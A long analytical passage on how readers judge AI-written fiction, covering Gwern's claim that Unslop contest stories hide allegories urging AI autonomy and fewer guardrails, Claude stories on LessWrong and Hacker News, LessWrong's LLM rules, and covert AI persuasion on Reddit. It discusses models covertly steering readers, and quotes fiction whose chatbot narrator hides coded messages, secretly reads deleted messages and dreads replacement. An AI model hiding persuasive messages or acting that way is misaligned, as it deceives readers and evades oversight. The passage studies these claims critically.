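We don't know whether it did. No reader is recorded as having supplied a twist, and people can enjoy a polite demon without imagining one. Brennan likens the premise to Paddington Bear and considers the story one of the better entries. The objection also doesn't fit the top-ranked story, which is also by ChatGPT. In it, a demon in a café persuades the narrator to say a name aloud, and the next morning the chair behind the President's desk is empty. Readers have to connect the two events themselves, but the story gives them enough to do so. Brennan criticises that story for imagery such as a tie "loosened like an afterthought", an objection closer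 to nostalgebraist's complaint about eyeball kicks.

It can be hard to tell whether a reader found a meaning in a passage or supplied it. Claude's alternative to the *Wolf Hall* passage describes a man whose letters have one meaning for spies, another for the recipient and a third "hidden even from himself". *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* objects that none of the passage's sentences justifies any other. A commenter answered that the passage was really good, and found several meanings in it, including one about Claude having to hide how it talks. Mentioning a hidden meaning cues readers to look for one, and a determined reader will usually find something.

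Carelessness is a poor explanation for the experts' verdicts, however. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts were paid to read closely and defend each choice with quotations, and they still came to prefer the fine-tuned model. They had also rejected the prompted models' prose, so they were not easily impressed. But this doesn't refute Brennan's specific point, because a short excerpt from a longer work has no ending to misread.

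A familiar shape isn't suspicious in itself. Human writers use it because it works, and readers fill gaps in their stories too. On the LessWrong page *how i tell human and ai flash fiction apart*, a reader calls the final inversion in Wurts's story wonderful, despite medieval-sounding vocabulary that they associate with bad writing. To test whether readers can be led to praise a story by its shape when the content is missing, researchers could ask them what the ending of Mr. Penrose's story revealed before asking them to rate it. If the people who described a twist also gave the highest ratings, that would support Brennan's explanation.

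## Hidden allegories in the 2026 Unslop fiction contest

Brennan suspected that readers of Mr. Penrose's story might have imagined a twist that wasn't there. By contrast, Gwern, who helped organise a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction, argued that many of the contest's stories carried a message about how people treat chatbots, and that most of the judges had missed it.

### The contest

The *'fiction by AI' tag* page on Gwern's website credits the Unslop contest to him and Aaron Silverbook of Hyperstition AI. "Hyperstition" is a term from the philosopher Nick Land and his circle for a fiction that helps to make itself true. Hyperstition AI applies the idea to language models, which learn partly from what people write about AI and might therefore come to resemble the villains of science fiction. To counteract this, Silverbook announced a corpus of five thousand AI-generated novels in *Silicon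 Morality Plays*. The novels retell existing plots, such as *Huckleberry Finn*'s, with a helpful AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". He intended them as training data, and the most he said for such prose was that some models could make it "nearly enjoyable to read".

In their call for entries, which Rachel Horst quotes in *Machining Friction*, the Unslop organisers complained that AI fiction "sucks" and asked for something better, not for stories about AI. Applicants had to explain what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. The organisers rejected a hundred applicants in the first round and more in the second, then bought each remaining entrant a subscription to Claude unless they asked for a different model.

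Stories had to be 500 to 10,000 words long and written entirely by an AI, with no editing afterwards. Entrants also had to submit their harness, the system of prompts and programs that guided the model from first idea to final draft. They were allowed to choose among finished stories. Horst completed six runs of her system, thought two of the results were good, and submitted her favourite.

The winner was "The June". A reader on the discussion forum The Motte summarised its plot: a man can turn experiences into dishes, the worst experiences taste best, and so he breaks up with his wife to cook the tastiest one. The narrator receives a medal for giving his life to "the preservation of feeling", then goes home, lies down in the dark and eats the day. A finalist who posts on the same forum, self_made_human, received $500 and regretted missing the full $10,000.

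Few people outside the contest admired the winner. One Hacker News commenter thought it read like the work of someone who cares what their MFA friends think, and another gave up a third of the way through because of the metaphors. Gwern praised the best entries only modestly, writing that he was "not upset" to have spent time on them and that careful editing could make them worth rereading.

### What Gwern claims

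According to Gwern, a large fraction of the stories can be read as allegories about chatbots, typically about "the powerlessness of AIs and the moral importance of giving AIs more autonomy". He calls this pattern "AI allegory steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. He thinks some of the stories also imply that developers should remove safety guardrails. He warns that this may be a new way for models to influence readers, and that even very good readers have trouble detecting it.

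Gwern names six stories from the contest, including "The June", "The Tallyman" and "Last Call". Another, which is untitled, is about an autistic elf and seems to have nothing to do with AI. On rereading it, Gwern took the elf for a prediction machine that has to generate endless text to do what other elves do naturally with their bodies. The *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory* on his website lists eighteen files of finalist and semifinalist stories, so the six are about a third of the total, but he offers them as examples, not a full count.

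*The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* quotes a proposed explanation from the contest's results page: models write well enough to satisfy very different prompts, from urban horror to martial-arts comedy, while small biases accumulate over thousands of words and pull each story towards the model's obsessions. This explanation doesn't require the model to hide a message on purpose, as the word "steganography" suggests. None of the judges had expected this pattern or was looking for it.

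"The June" shows how easily a story can be read as an allegory about language models. A language model also takes in human experience and turns it into something for other people to consume. But so does a novelist, and fiction about writers often features a man who wrecks his marriage for better material. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* points out that much human writing is, implicitly or otherwise, about humans writing. A model that has learned from such fiction might write a story about making art, and a reader who knows that a model wrote it could take it for a story about being a model.

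### The Tallyman

Several Hacker News readers tested the claim on "The Tallyman", a horror story about a creature that collects debts. One could find neither the allegory nor its moral, and suggested that the obsession was the reader's own. Another quickly saw that the creature resembles an AI, because people have woken it, it thinks like a calculating machine, and it can't collect until it has balanced the account. But they couldn't find the moral either. The rules seem to be the creature's own, and nothing in the story suggests that they shouldn't exist.

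Gwern replied that the identification was "extremely obvious" and cited three passages. In the first, the creature has "a clerk's voice, the kind that says may I help you ten thousand times" without meaning it, which he took to be the voice of a chatbot assistant. In another, a woman opens a book so that the creature can watch, appeals to the creature's own nature, "the thing you can't not do", and dares it to tell her she is wrong. It answers, "You are not wrong." Gwern compared this to a jailbreak, in which a user gets a chatbot to break its rules by giving it the right text to read.

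Gwern's evidence for the moral is the last passage, in which the creature explains, with "something near regret", "I cannot take less than I am owed. I cannot take more." Monsters in this kind of horror don't normally feel regret, so Gwern thinks the story presents a being that would show mercy if its rules allowed it. The characters respond by preparing better and controlling the creature more tightly. He takes this as irony, and hopes readers will see through it and conclude that people should instead loosen the constraints and give such beings good values.

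The clerk's voice is the best of this evidence, but it fits a bored clerk just as well. The regretful speech has an older parallel in *The Merchant of Venice*, where Portia fails to persuade the moneylender Shylock to show mercy, then rules that he may cut neither less nor more than a pound of flesh. A model that has learned from Shakespeare and his many imitators doesn't need to draw on its own situation to write about a collector who must take exactly what the contract allows.

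The argument for the moral is weaker still because it depends on irony. The characters tighten their control over the creature, and Gwern reads this as ironic support for autonomy. If they had freed the creature and all had gone well, the story would have supported autonomy openly. Since either ending could fit this reading, the actual ending is little evidence for it.

Gwern concedes that an allegory hidden this well can't be very elaborate. It has to fit into the gaps in the surface story, and he doubts that a model can do enough concealed planning and revision to make it rich. He therefore rejects his own more ambitious reading, in which the Tallyman stands for AI-run corporations that nobody can shut down. He thinks this reading would make a good revision, but that the model didn't intend it. He also admits that he should perhaps have chosen an easier example. Limiting the claim to a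 simple allegory makes it more believable, since the model would need to do less hidden planning, but also harder to test, because a rough allegory fits more stories by accident.

### One story, opposite morals

Gwern also includes two short stories that Claude Mythos Preview wrote on request in a Slack channel at Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic printed both in the model's system card, a report it published in April 2026. In "the handoff", the narrator finds a note from a predecessor, doesn't remember writing it but remembers "the logic of it", and adds to it for whoever comes next. The narrator clearly resembles a chatbot that starts each conversation without memories, though the story contains no argument for more freedom. The parallel may have come from the model's surroundings. When Anthropic moved the same Slack bot to a newer version of the model, the bot mentioned reading its "continuity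 notes" and compared this to waking up with someone else's diary.

In "The Sign Painter", Teodor spends thirty-nine years resenting customers who want plain signs, and keeps his ornate versions on a shelf. He makes peace with the disappointment after watching an apprentice suffer it too, and tells her, "The plain one is the gift." The story works well as an allegory of a chatbot whose users want only a fraction of what it can do, but its moral seems to be that one should accept this. That moral appalled the blogger Coagulopath (2026), who read the story as a sermon for plainness and efficiency by a chatbot that considers unhelpfulness a grave sin.

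Gwern's reading is still possible, since the apprentice objects that keeping her best work to herself "feels like not using", and a reader may remember her complaint better than Teodor's contentment. But if the story can be read as either a protest against servitude or an endorsement of it, readers can agree that it is about chatbots and still disagree about what it teaches.

### Where the theme might come from

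Some Hacker News commenters agreed that the theme was there and proposed causes. One suggested that training constantly reminds models that they are friendly, helpful AIs, so the subject is already present when they begin to write. Another suspected that companies steer their models this way on purpose. A sceptic replied that a company with such fine control would have used it to remove the "It's not X, it's Y" construction.

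The system card gives some evidence that models have favourite themes. When a user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over, it often made up long stories. Anthropic says these "often touch on loneliness or a desire to be heard", with mysterious figures who seem to represent the user, the model or both. But Anthropic gives no count, and a user who repeats "hi" and ignores every answer has largely suggested that theme. A more controlled test let two copies of a model talk freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience. So models do have such preoccupations, and these differ from one model to the next. Since the organisers supplied Claude by default, a theme common in the contest might be specific to Claude rather than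 typical of language models in general.

The entrants also brought themes of their own. Horst explains in *Notes on building a fiction machine* that she designed her whole system around the border between people and computers. The system asked each character 35 questions, including what they could do that a machine couldn't. Her semifinalist story, "Warm Prior", is openly about AI. In the passage on Gwern's site, a man uploads audio and text of someone he misses, then chooses from a menu how the resulting model should behave in cases of doubt (Horst, 2026).

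Gwern thinks two of the stories have the clearest message, and one of them is D. Bohdan's "Last Call". Bohdan said on Hacker News that he wanted prose influenced by Harlan Ellison. Ellison's best-known story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", is about a computer that tortures the last humans because it hates its makers for giving it a mind but no freedom. If the harness for "Last Call" mentioned Ellison, the model could have taken the theme of a trapped machine from that story. Bohdan published his harness and transcripts, which include the model's work at each stage, so readers who suspect an allegory in his stories can look for where it first appears.

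### Opinions of AI and opinions of the story

Gwern worries that these stories change what readers think about AI. Pity for a chatbot-like character might also make readers judge the stories more kindly. The contest offers hardly any evidence for either effect.

As far as is known, nobody asked the judges for their views on AI autonomy before and after they read the entries. A judge who pities the Tallyman may later be readier to pity a chatbot that complains about its rules. But readers have no obvious reason to apply the story's lesson to chatbots unless they notice the parallel, and if they notice it, they can argue with the lesson, as the Hacker News readers did. Horst cites a 2026 paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, which found that fictional accounts of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs in the training data changed how models behaved. That finding is about models rather than human readers,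 and the accounts were openly about AI.

An allegory should also be less likely to win praise for a story if it is hidden. Readers who don't notice that a debt collector or a sign painter stands for a chatbot will sympathize with the character as they would with any other, and they have no reason to extend that sympathy to the model that wrote the story.

The results don't suggest that allegories helped. "The June" won, and "The Tallyman" also reached the final. But judging by the file names in the directory, only one of the four entrants whose semifinal stories Gwern calls allegories became a finalist, compared with four of the other eight. The numbers are small, and he may consider some of those eight stories allegories too.

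In one anecdote about sympathy and esteem, Self_made_human wrote on The Motte that his semifinalist story "The Bowl" made him sob when he first read it, and that he knew then he wouldn't get anything better. His tears evidently raised his opinion of the story. But he also thought that owning a Labrador was the key to understanding it, had given the model a large collection of his own writing to work from, and hoped to win. Another forum member couldn't work out the plot.

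### How to test for a hidden allegory

Much of the material for a proper test already exists. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 human-written stories from published anthologies, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five other models. Each prompt therefore has a human story and up to five model-written ones, with an average length of about 4,750 words. The human stories come from Books3, a collection of books that dates from 2020, so their writers could have written about robots but not about life as a ChatGPT-style assistant. Any allegory about such a life that readers find in these stories must come from the readers themselves.

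The study found that model-written stories resembled one another in their narrative choices more than human ones did, which fits Gwern's idea that models drift towards the same few places. But the models also tended to over-explain their themes. Horst, too, was "constantly fighting" her system to stop it from explaining metaphors and adding morals. A model with this habit seems unlikely to conceal messages in its stories, unless the theme it explains differs from the one it hides.

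For the test, researchers would choose prompts that cover many genres and don't mention AI, and they would include every story the models produce. They would also vary the instructions, for example by asking the model to tell the story of somebody else writing a story, as one Hacker News commenter suggested. If the chatbot theme faded under that instruction, the model's usual role as an assistant would be a likely source of the theme.

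The people coding the stories shouldn't know who wrote them or what the researchers expect. Asking "Is this about a chatbot?" would reveal the hypothesis, so coders should rate how well each story fits several allegories, such as a chatbot, a servant, a child or a colonised people. The communist revolution would be a useful decoy, an idea taken from the Hacker News joke about Senator McCarthy. If it fits the stories as well as the chatbot does, the chatbot reading mainly shows that people are good at finding allegories. Coders should separately judge whether each story favours freedom, tighter control or acceptance, because "The Sign Painter" could score highly as a chatbot allegory without supporting autonomy.

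Coders may recognise a model's prose and guess what to look for. Russell and colleagues reduced stories to structured summaries of features such as character and plot. Such summaries would hide the style but lose details like the clerk's voice, so it would be worth coding both the summaries and the full stories. Researchers should also measure how often coders agree beyond chance. In Russell and colleagues' study, people and the model that coded the stories scored 0.84 out of 1 on one such measure, Cohen's kappa, for simpler questions about narrative. Agreement about hidden morals would probably be lower.

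Finally, researchers need to know how often coders find an allegory when there is one. They can measure this by asking models to write allegories on purpose and mixing them in with the other stories.

The results would show how much a coder's "yes" is worth. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(yes, if a chatbot theme shaped the story) / P(yes, if it did not).

The planted allegories provide an estimate of the ratio's numerator, and the old human stories provide an estimate of its denominator. Multiplying the initial odds that a chatbot theme shaped a story by this ratio gives the odds after a yes. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that, before anyone reads it, a story has a 20% chance of having been shaped by such a theme, or odds of 1 to 4.

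| | Loose question: could this be about a chatbot? | Strict question: does a chatbot fit better than every decoy? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, planted allegories | 90% | 60% |
| Yes, old human stories | 40% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.25 | 12 |
| Chance after a yes | 36% | 75% |

The loose question identifies more of the real allegories, but so many other stories also pass that a story that passes still probably doesn't have one. The strict question misses four in ten real allegories, but passing it is much stronger evidence of an allegory. Gwern's readings are closer to the loose question because he reread the elf story already knowing what he hoped to find.

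The judges' failure to notice an allegory is slight evidence against there being one, rather than evidence that one was well hidden. If a coder answered "no" to the strict question, the chance of an allegory would fall from 20% to about 10%. The judges' silence is weaker evidence than that because they weren't looking for allegories.

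## Model-written stories on LessWrong and Hacker News

Everyone who judged the Unslop stories knew that a model had written them. Readers also knew this about two stories that Bjartur posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI and vote on posts. On Hacker News, where people vote on links and discuss them, readers praised another story by Claude before they learned that a model had written it.

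### Two stories in Bjartur's style

In October 2025, Bjartur gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 everything he had written and asked for a similar story that focused on the parts of his style that are funny and "invoke feeling". He also told it to "Look into your latent space for that thing that predicts emotion and humour". (A model's latent space is the numerical form in which it represents text internally.) He published the result in *Experiments With Sonnet 4.5′s Fiction*. Because he had asked for a moving story, any attempt in it to move readers is not evidence of a habit left by training.

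In "The Empathy Gym", a therapist sends Marcus to a basement in San Francisco where emotionally blocked professionals learn to feel. They wear helmets that show their emotions as colours, such as blue for sadness and green for contentment. Marcus's helmet stays a muddy brown until he starts to let himself be sad, and by the end he can cry. The helmets are a good comic idea, but they also mean that readers don't have to work out what anyone feels. ChatGPT's tendency to state its themes, which Weisberg noticed, makes reading easier in a similar way.

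Bjartur found the story good enough to be "mildly dispiriting". One commenter said it contained the first funny joke they had seen from a language model. In the joke, a man named Blake says he has come because of his company's culture problems, which turn out to be that people keep crying in meetings and he doesn't know what to do. Another commenter placed the story between 7 and 11 on a 14-step scale by the science fiction editor Teresa Nielsen Hayden, which sorts unsolicited manuscripts from the illiterate to the ones an editor should buy. That put it ahead of most of what strangers used to send to publishers. Several people thought the ending was weak or too happy, and preferred Bjartur's own stories.

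One critic described the story's faults in detail. At the start, Marcus counts how often his therapist says "concerning", and the record is seventeen. In the last line she laughs, and Marcus says, "Seventeen times was definitely the record." The line sounds like a clever callback, but nobody has been counting laughs. The critic also objected that the story presents a silly kind of therapy as a joke and then has it work. They suggested that Bjartur had "hoodwinked" himself, because Claude had reflected enough of his taste back at him to make the story seem better than it was.

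That would be a literary form of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a writer's taste instead of his opinions. But Bjartur had asked for an imitation, so resembling his work was part of doing the task well. Another commenter didn't think the story resembled his work much, and called it a Claude story because technology is allowed to be good in it and the hero isn't complicit in a system he hates. To test whether writers overrate imitations of themselves, researchers could have Claude imitate several writers and ask each writer to rate all the imitations.

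Bjartur repeated the experiment in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. He thought its first attempt, about a man uploaded to a computer, was serviceable but typical of science fiction from writing programmes. He gave Claude another prompt and got "Fifty Minutes". He hadn't asked for a story about therapy either time, and wondered whether Claude was trying to tell him something. But a commenter who had tried the same experiment a few months earlier got a story that didn't mention therapy.

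He considered "Fifty Minutes" a significant improvement on "The Empathy Gym". He found only one of its jokes funny, the narrator's dislike of its own market-tested laugh. The reader who found the story moving also said it was better than anything they could write, but clearly not as good as Bjartur's fiction. Another thought it was all right but expected to be bored by a second story like it, and a third thought it seemed aimed at children.

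### Compliments inside "Fifty Minutes"

Besides praising Jessica's sentence, the narrator trades compliments with Todd on dialogue that one model wrote. In an earlier session, Todd says that Jessica misses him the way people miss a restaurant that has closed, not enough to have gone there more often when it was open. The narrator considers this the most perceptive thing Todd has ever said, raises its estimate of his intelligence from 94 to 96, and tells him it is "a vivid metaphor". Todd soon replies, "You're so good at this."

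Todd's line is good, and many readers would probably have liked it without the narrator's compliment. The compliment is also a joke, since it awards only two points on a scale of 300. The praise for Jessica's sentence is stronger. The narrator calls it perfect and better than most novels, gives it more thought than it gave to proving Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and expects to remember it for as long as it exists. It then tells Todd that the sentence is beautiful, and he says he almost cried, so both characters have shown readers how to respond.

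A less obvious example comes when Todd complains about how Jessica loads the dishwasher. The narrator tells him that he can optimise the system or the relationship, and should ask himself which matters more. Todd goes quiet, says "Damn", and asks whether that applies to everything. The narrator says it does, and applies it to its makers' code, their business and itself. The advice is fairly ordinary, but Todd's reaction makes it sound like a discovery. That makes it a better candidate for undeserved praise than Jessica's sentence, which probably doesn't need the narrator's help.

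Todd also calls the chatbot the best therapist he has ever had, says it has helped him more than any of his four or so human therapists, and feels there is "something actually in there". His praise is partly a joke at his expense, because he has no idea whom he is talking to. The narrator admits that his approval sets off its reward circuitry, and that RLHF taught it to validate clients before redirecting them. Readers would expect a joke about RLHF in a satire about a therapy chatbot, though a suspicious reader could take these remarks as a model's account of its own training.

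Readers who liked the story did not mention its contradictions. In session 8, the narrator dreads being replaced by a version "that has never solved the Riemann hypothesis", which implies that the narrator has solved this famous math problem. But on its last night it tries to solve it and fails. It also says it has held 2,847 therapy sessions, and later that it has 2,847 active clients. Such slips are among the few faults in fiction that anyone can check. Readers may have missed them because they were absorbed in the jokes and the sadness, but people also miss similar slips in novels by human authors, or notice them and don't care.

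### A narrator who is about to disappear

The story ends when the narrator is erased. An engineer named Kevin is going to install a new model that has a better laugh and has never heard of Todd. Todd doesn't know this is their last session, and they agree to meet at the same time next week. The narrator spends its last night listening to Todd's dishwasher and composing a lullaby, and its final sentence breaks off.

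One commenter found the story better than expected, though not very subtle, and thought Claude was trying to convince people that it has a rich inner life. They worried mostly about other people, fearing that a story like this could suck someone who used Claude uncritically into an "epistemic black hole".

Another commenter doubted that the story drew on Claude's inner life. They argued that the order in which the narrator experiences things is very unlikely to match what conducting therapy would be like for Claude, if it is like anything. The narrator remembers Todd from one week to the next and sits in the dark between sessions, as a lonely person might. The commenter concluded that the story had taught them only about Claude's training data. This is a good reason not to read "Fifty Minutes" as Claude's account of its own experience, but a story that gets a chatbot's experience wrong can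 still make people feel sorry for the chatbot.

The sadness may also come from Bjartur. The commenter who felt that "The Empathy Gym" lacked complicit heroes considered them typical of his fiction, and "Fifty Minutes" has one. Its narrator works for a company whose business it calls predatory, and secretly reads the messages that Jessica deletes. Claude had all of Bjartur's stories to imitate, so nobody can tell from this one whether the unhappy AI was Claude's idea or Bjartur's. Giving Claude the same instructions with the works of a writer who never mentions computers would help settle this. The narrator also tells readers openly that it has hidden coded messages in its replies to clients 37 times, whereas the allegories that Gwern suspected in the Unslop contest would have been covert.

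### Why the threads can't settle the matter

Bjartur's readers knew that Claude had written the stories, but their comments cannot show whether the stories deserved the praise.

Readers usually don't know how many drafts the person posting a story threw away. Suppose someone has a model write n stories from the same prompt and always recognises the best one. On average, that story will be better than a fraction n/(n + 1) of everything the model would write from that prompt. This means the best of two beats 67% of the model's work, the best of ten beats 91%, and the best of fifty beats 98%. Bjartur chose between only two stories, from different prompts, so his selection was mild. The best of fifty stories may deserve its praise, but readers who assume it is typical will think too highly of the model.

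The person who introduces a story can also affect what readers think of it. *Ok AI Can Write Pretty Good Fiction Now* gives its verdict in the title, before readers get to the very short story by Claude Opus 4. The author had argued three months earlier that AI couldn't yet write good fiction, and someone who has changed their mind is persuasive. Bjartur is similarly persuasive because he writes fiction himself, says he is terrified of AI fiction, and has no obvious wish to find it good.

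His introductions could also have lowered readers' opinions. In October 2025 he said that he planned to spend whatever time he had left being better than language models at writing fiction, and that he had thought he had about a year. Readers who liked him had reason to reassure him, and one said they would be sad if he stopped writing. People who told him that Claude's story wasn't as good as his own may have been both honest and kind, and the thread doesn't show how much each contributed.

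Votes are no more reliable, because people can see how others have voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this effect in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a randomised experiment on a news site whose users voted on one another's comments. They gave some of 101,281 new comments one upvote, gave others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. Downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

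Early praise could therefore help a mediocre story as well as a good one. But the experiment tested votes on comments, and writing that a story moved you takes more conviction than clicking an arrow. Written opinions can still shift. A LessWrong moderator described a user who thought a model-written comment was decent, then changed their mind after others criticised it. The critics may have pointed out real faults, or the user may just not have wanted to be the only one who liked it. The moderator had also seen clearly model-written posts reach about 20 points.

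Individual scores are hard to interpret. In *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one user reports that a comment they wrote with Claude's help got 13 upvotes, while a comment they wrote unaided in the same discussion got one. Claude may have expressed their thoughts more clearly, which is what they use it for, but the higher-scoring comment may also have made a better point or been lucky with its first few votes.

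The commenters were also self-selected, like the voters in Lawrence's test. Many knew Bjartur's own fiction and could compare Claude's stories with it, but that meant comparing the best stories of a writer they had chosen to follow with one quick attempt by a model. A fairer comparison would use a story that Bjartur wrote in an afternoon from the same instructions, with the authors' names removed from both.

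### Praise before disclosure

The response to "Warranty Void If Regenerated" was closer to a blind test, though nobody planned it. The story is about Tom, who deals with the faults of AI-written software for farmers. Hacker News user Stwerner posted a link to it in March 2026 without mentioning AI. Early commenters called it excellent, and one cried as they finished it. That reader hoped that, whatever AI does to the world, people will "still tell such stories and share how we feel".

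Another reader enjoyed the story but noticed a contradiction. A farmer named Carol says she has been under-watering a patch of land on purpose for thirty years, but a paragraph later Tom thinks she doesn't know she does it. The reader asked whether this was a mistake, a misunderstanding, a sign of AI assistance or a deliberate comment on AI. Stwerner confirmed that AI had helped and said the experiment began with asking Claude to explain things through stories.

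When Stwerner explained this at the top of another Hacker News thread, which reached 520 points, commenters were much more troubled. One reader learned only from the comments that the story was AI-written and felt "genuinely had", though they still thought the writing was good, like something out of The New Yorker. Another had been moved to find that somebody shared their feelings, and felt betrayed when it seemed that nobody had.

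These two readers lost something that mattered to them, but the one who felt "had" didn't think less of the prose. A third reader did change their opinion of the story. They had noticed that it didn't quite match how people develop software with AI, and had assumed that a journalist without a technical background was imagining an optimistic future. The mismatches were interesting to them as one person's view, but they said that without such a person, "interestingly wrong" became just "wrong".

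This clearly describes how an assumed author can raise a reader's opinion of a text. Readers often give an author the benefit of the doubt, and treat an oddity as a point of view or a joke until they learn otherwise. The reader who noticed Carol's contradiction did this when they wondered whether it was deliberate. Critics of AI fiction may give it too little benefit of the doubt, since a story can be worth interpreting whoever wrote it. One commenter argued that readers have always supplied the humanity in a text themselves.

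Some readers said they had disliked the writing before they knew it was by a model. One thought it was poor early on, then realised about a third of the way through that a model had written it. Another didn't realise, but felt the writing wasn't very good. They may be right, but they said so after finding out, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. A more useful criticism was about a cup of "adequate coffee". The text calls the coffee adequate but doesn't describe its temperature or taste, so readers have to accept the verdict. The praise for Jessica's sentence in "Fifty Minutes" also comes without reasons, but readers can see the sentence and disagree.

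Stwerner was open about Claude's role when asked and doesn't seem to have intended a trick. But one commenter pointed out that the story's page had no notice, so people who followed the link before reading the comments assumed a human author, as readers usually do. Telling people afterwards may be worse than telling them first. In the label experiments, people saw the AI label before they started reading and rated the story slightly lower, whereas some Hacker News readers learned of Claude's role only after they had come to trust a human author who didn't exist.

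The story also wasn't Claude's work alone. Stwerner had spent a couple of months preparing descriptions of the fictional world and style guides, then about two weeks cutting fluff and phrases typical of language models. One commenter argued that anything readers enjoyed must have come from the human's contribution. Someone could test that by publishing Claude's drafts beside the final version. People on Hacker News also vote for links that start a good argument, as this one did, so its 520 points may not all reflect the story's quality.

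### A company's favourite stories

Anthropic had more reason than Bjartur or Stwerner to show its model at its best. It printed "The Sign Painter" and "the handoff" in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, among what it called its favourite quotes from the model's Slack bot. It did not give the prompts or say how many other stories the bot had written. The model also had some part in the selection, since the bot was instructed to speak when addressed or when it had something thoughtful or funny to add. It had rated at least one of its own jokes 8 out of 10 when deciding to post it.

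Coagulopath asked what the prompt was and treated "The Sign Painter" as close to the worst that the model could do. He saw no sign that Anthropic had given the model examples or let it revise, or that anyone had picked the best of many attempts. He is probably right about the prompting, since these were casual requests in a chat channel. But someone chose the stories for a list of favourites, and readers can't tell how many there were to choose from.

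Coagulopath conceded that the prose didn't sound ridiculously AI-written, but thought the story tried for emotional effects it hadn't earned. At the end, Teodor finds he doesn't mind that his apprentice paints cleaner lines than he does. Coagulopath objected that nothing had suggested Teodor would mind, and called the apprentice useless because Teodor has his change of heart without her.

The text doesn't fully support either objection. Teodor notices early on that she can paint a line as clean as his. This prepares for the moment when she surpasses him, though the story never shows him being jealous. His anger fades as he watches her repaint her design without its ornament and then wash her brushes too hard, as he has for decades. He tells her that seeing it from the outside changed his mind. In the last paragraph, he washes the brushes gently. The story describes Teodor's change of mind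 by saying that something that had been standing up in him "sat down". Coagulopath laughs at this description, and many readers will agree with Coagulopath.

His best objection is to the story's argument for plain signs. Teodor says that a sign has failed if someone a hundred yards away has to look twice, but the flourish he wanted to put on COFFEE was too small to confuse anyone about what the shop sold. The story makes Teodor's conclusion sound wise even though its example doesn't support it.

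Coagulopath knew that a model had written the story, and says he will never use one for creative writing. Prejudice may not explain his oversights, since he was writing a comic review and critics are careless with human authors too. "The Sign Painter" also contains less self-praise than "Fifty Minutes". The apprentice calls Teodor's unsold signs beautiful, but readers can't see the signs, so her opinion does little to make the surrounding prose seem better.

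### LessWrong's rules

In March 2026, LessWrong adopted new rules on model-written text, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Earlier rules told authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to avoid the typical AI-assistant style. In practice, these rules amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

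The new rules cover text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. Authors must put such text in a visually distinct block that names the model, or in a labelled collapsible section. The rules don't apply to light editing by a model, or to facts, arguments and examples that the author found with its help but wrote up in their own words. Software scores the text outside the blocks for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. This now applies to established users as well as new ones. Stories like Bjartur's remain welcome if people want to read them, but a new user's post will probably not be approved if it consists mainly of such blocks.

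The moderators' main reason is that readers want to engage with the mind behind the words. If someone posts "I was surprised by this" and a model made up the surprise, the sentence is false. That reason applies poorly to fiction, whose narrators report feelings that nobody had. One moderator gave a reason that fits fiction better. Posting something implies that each part of it is worth reading, and a model can produce pages that nobody has vouched for.

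The label itself affects readers' judgement. A contributor who dictates his posts and has a model tidy them up said he would expect a marked block to be slop and might skip it. A moderator replied that they had tried hard to make the blocks unobtrusive. But the change of font was so subtle that another person involved in the design at first thought only the paragraph with the model's name on it was AI-written. A more noticeable label would inform more readers but might also put more of them off.

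The software can catch an author who pastes in a model's story without a label, but only if the text doesn't score below the threshold. The rules also allow a person to take a plot from a model and write it out themselves. Moderators don't trust authors to judge whether they truly stand behind text that a model helped to write, because they have seen even highly rated users get this wrong.

A correct label also doesn't show how the author chose the story. The rules don't require authors to publish their prompts or mention the drafts they rejected. Bjartur's readers learned about the uploaded man only because one of them asked how he had made "Fifty Minutes".

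## Undisclosed model-written comments on Reddit

LessWrong requires authors to mark text that a model wrote. The Reddit forum r/changemyview also bans undisclosed AI writing, but a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written comments there for four months to see whether the comments could change people's minds.

The forum has almost four million members, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply awards it a "delta". The researchers ran their experiment from November 2024 to March 2025 and then told the moderators, who announced it to the forum on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The researchers have stayed anonymous and never formally published the study. Its results come from a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they shared with the moderators and later withdrew from public view.

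### The best of sixteen replies

The researchers' system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models were given only the post. In the personalised condition, they were also given the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

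For each post, the system generated sixteen replies, and a model judge picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account that seemed to belong to an ordinary person posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

| Condition | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 96.5 |
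| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 98.2 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

These rates come from 478 posts. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but left out those that had since disappeared. Counts of all the comments range from 1,532 in the archive the moderators released to 1,783 in a report by The Decoder.

Profiling the posters made almost no difference, since the gap between 16.8% and 18.0% could easily be due to chance. The replies modelled on people's winning comments did worst, so the models' success probably didn't come from copying what already worked on the forum.

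### Invented lives

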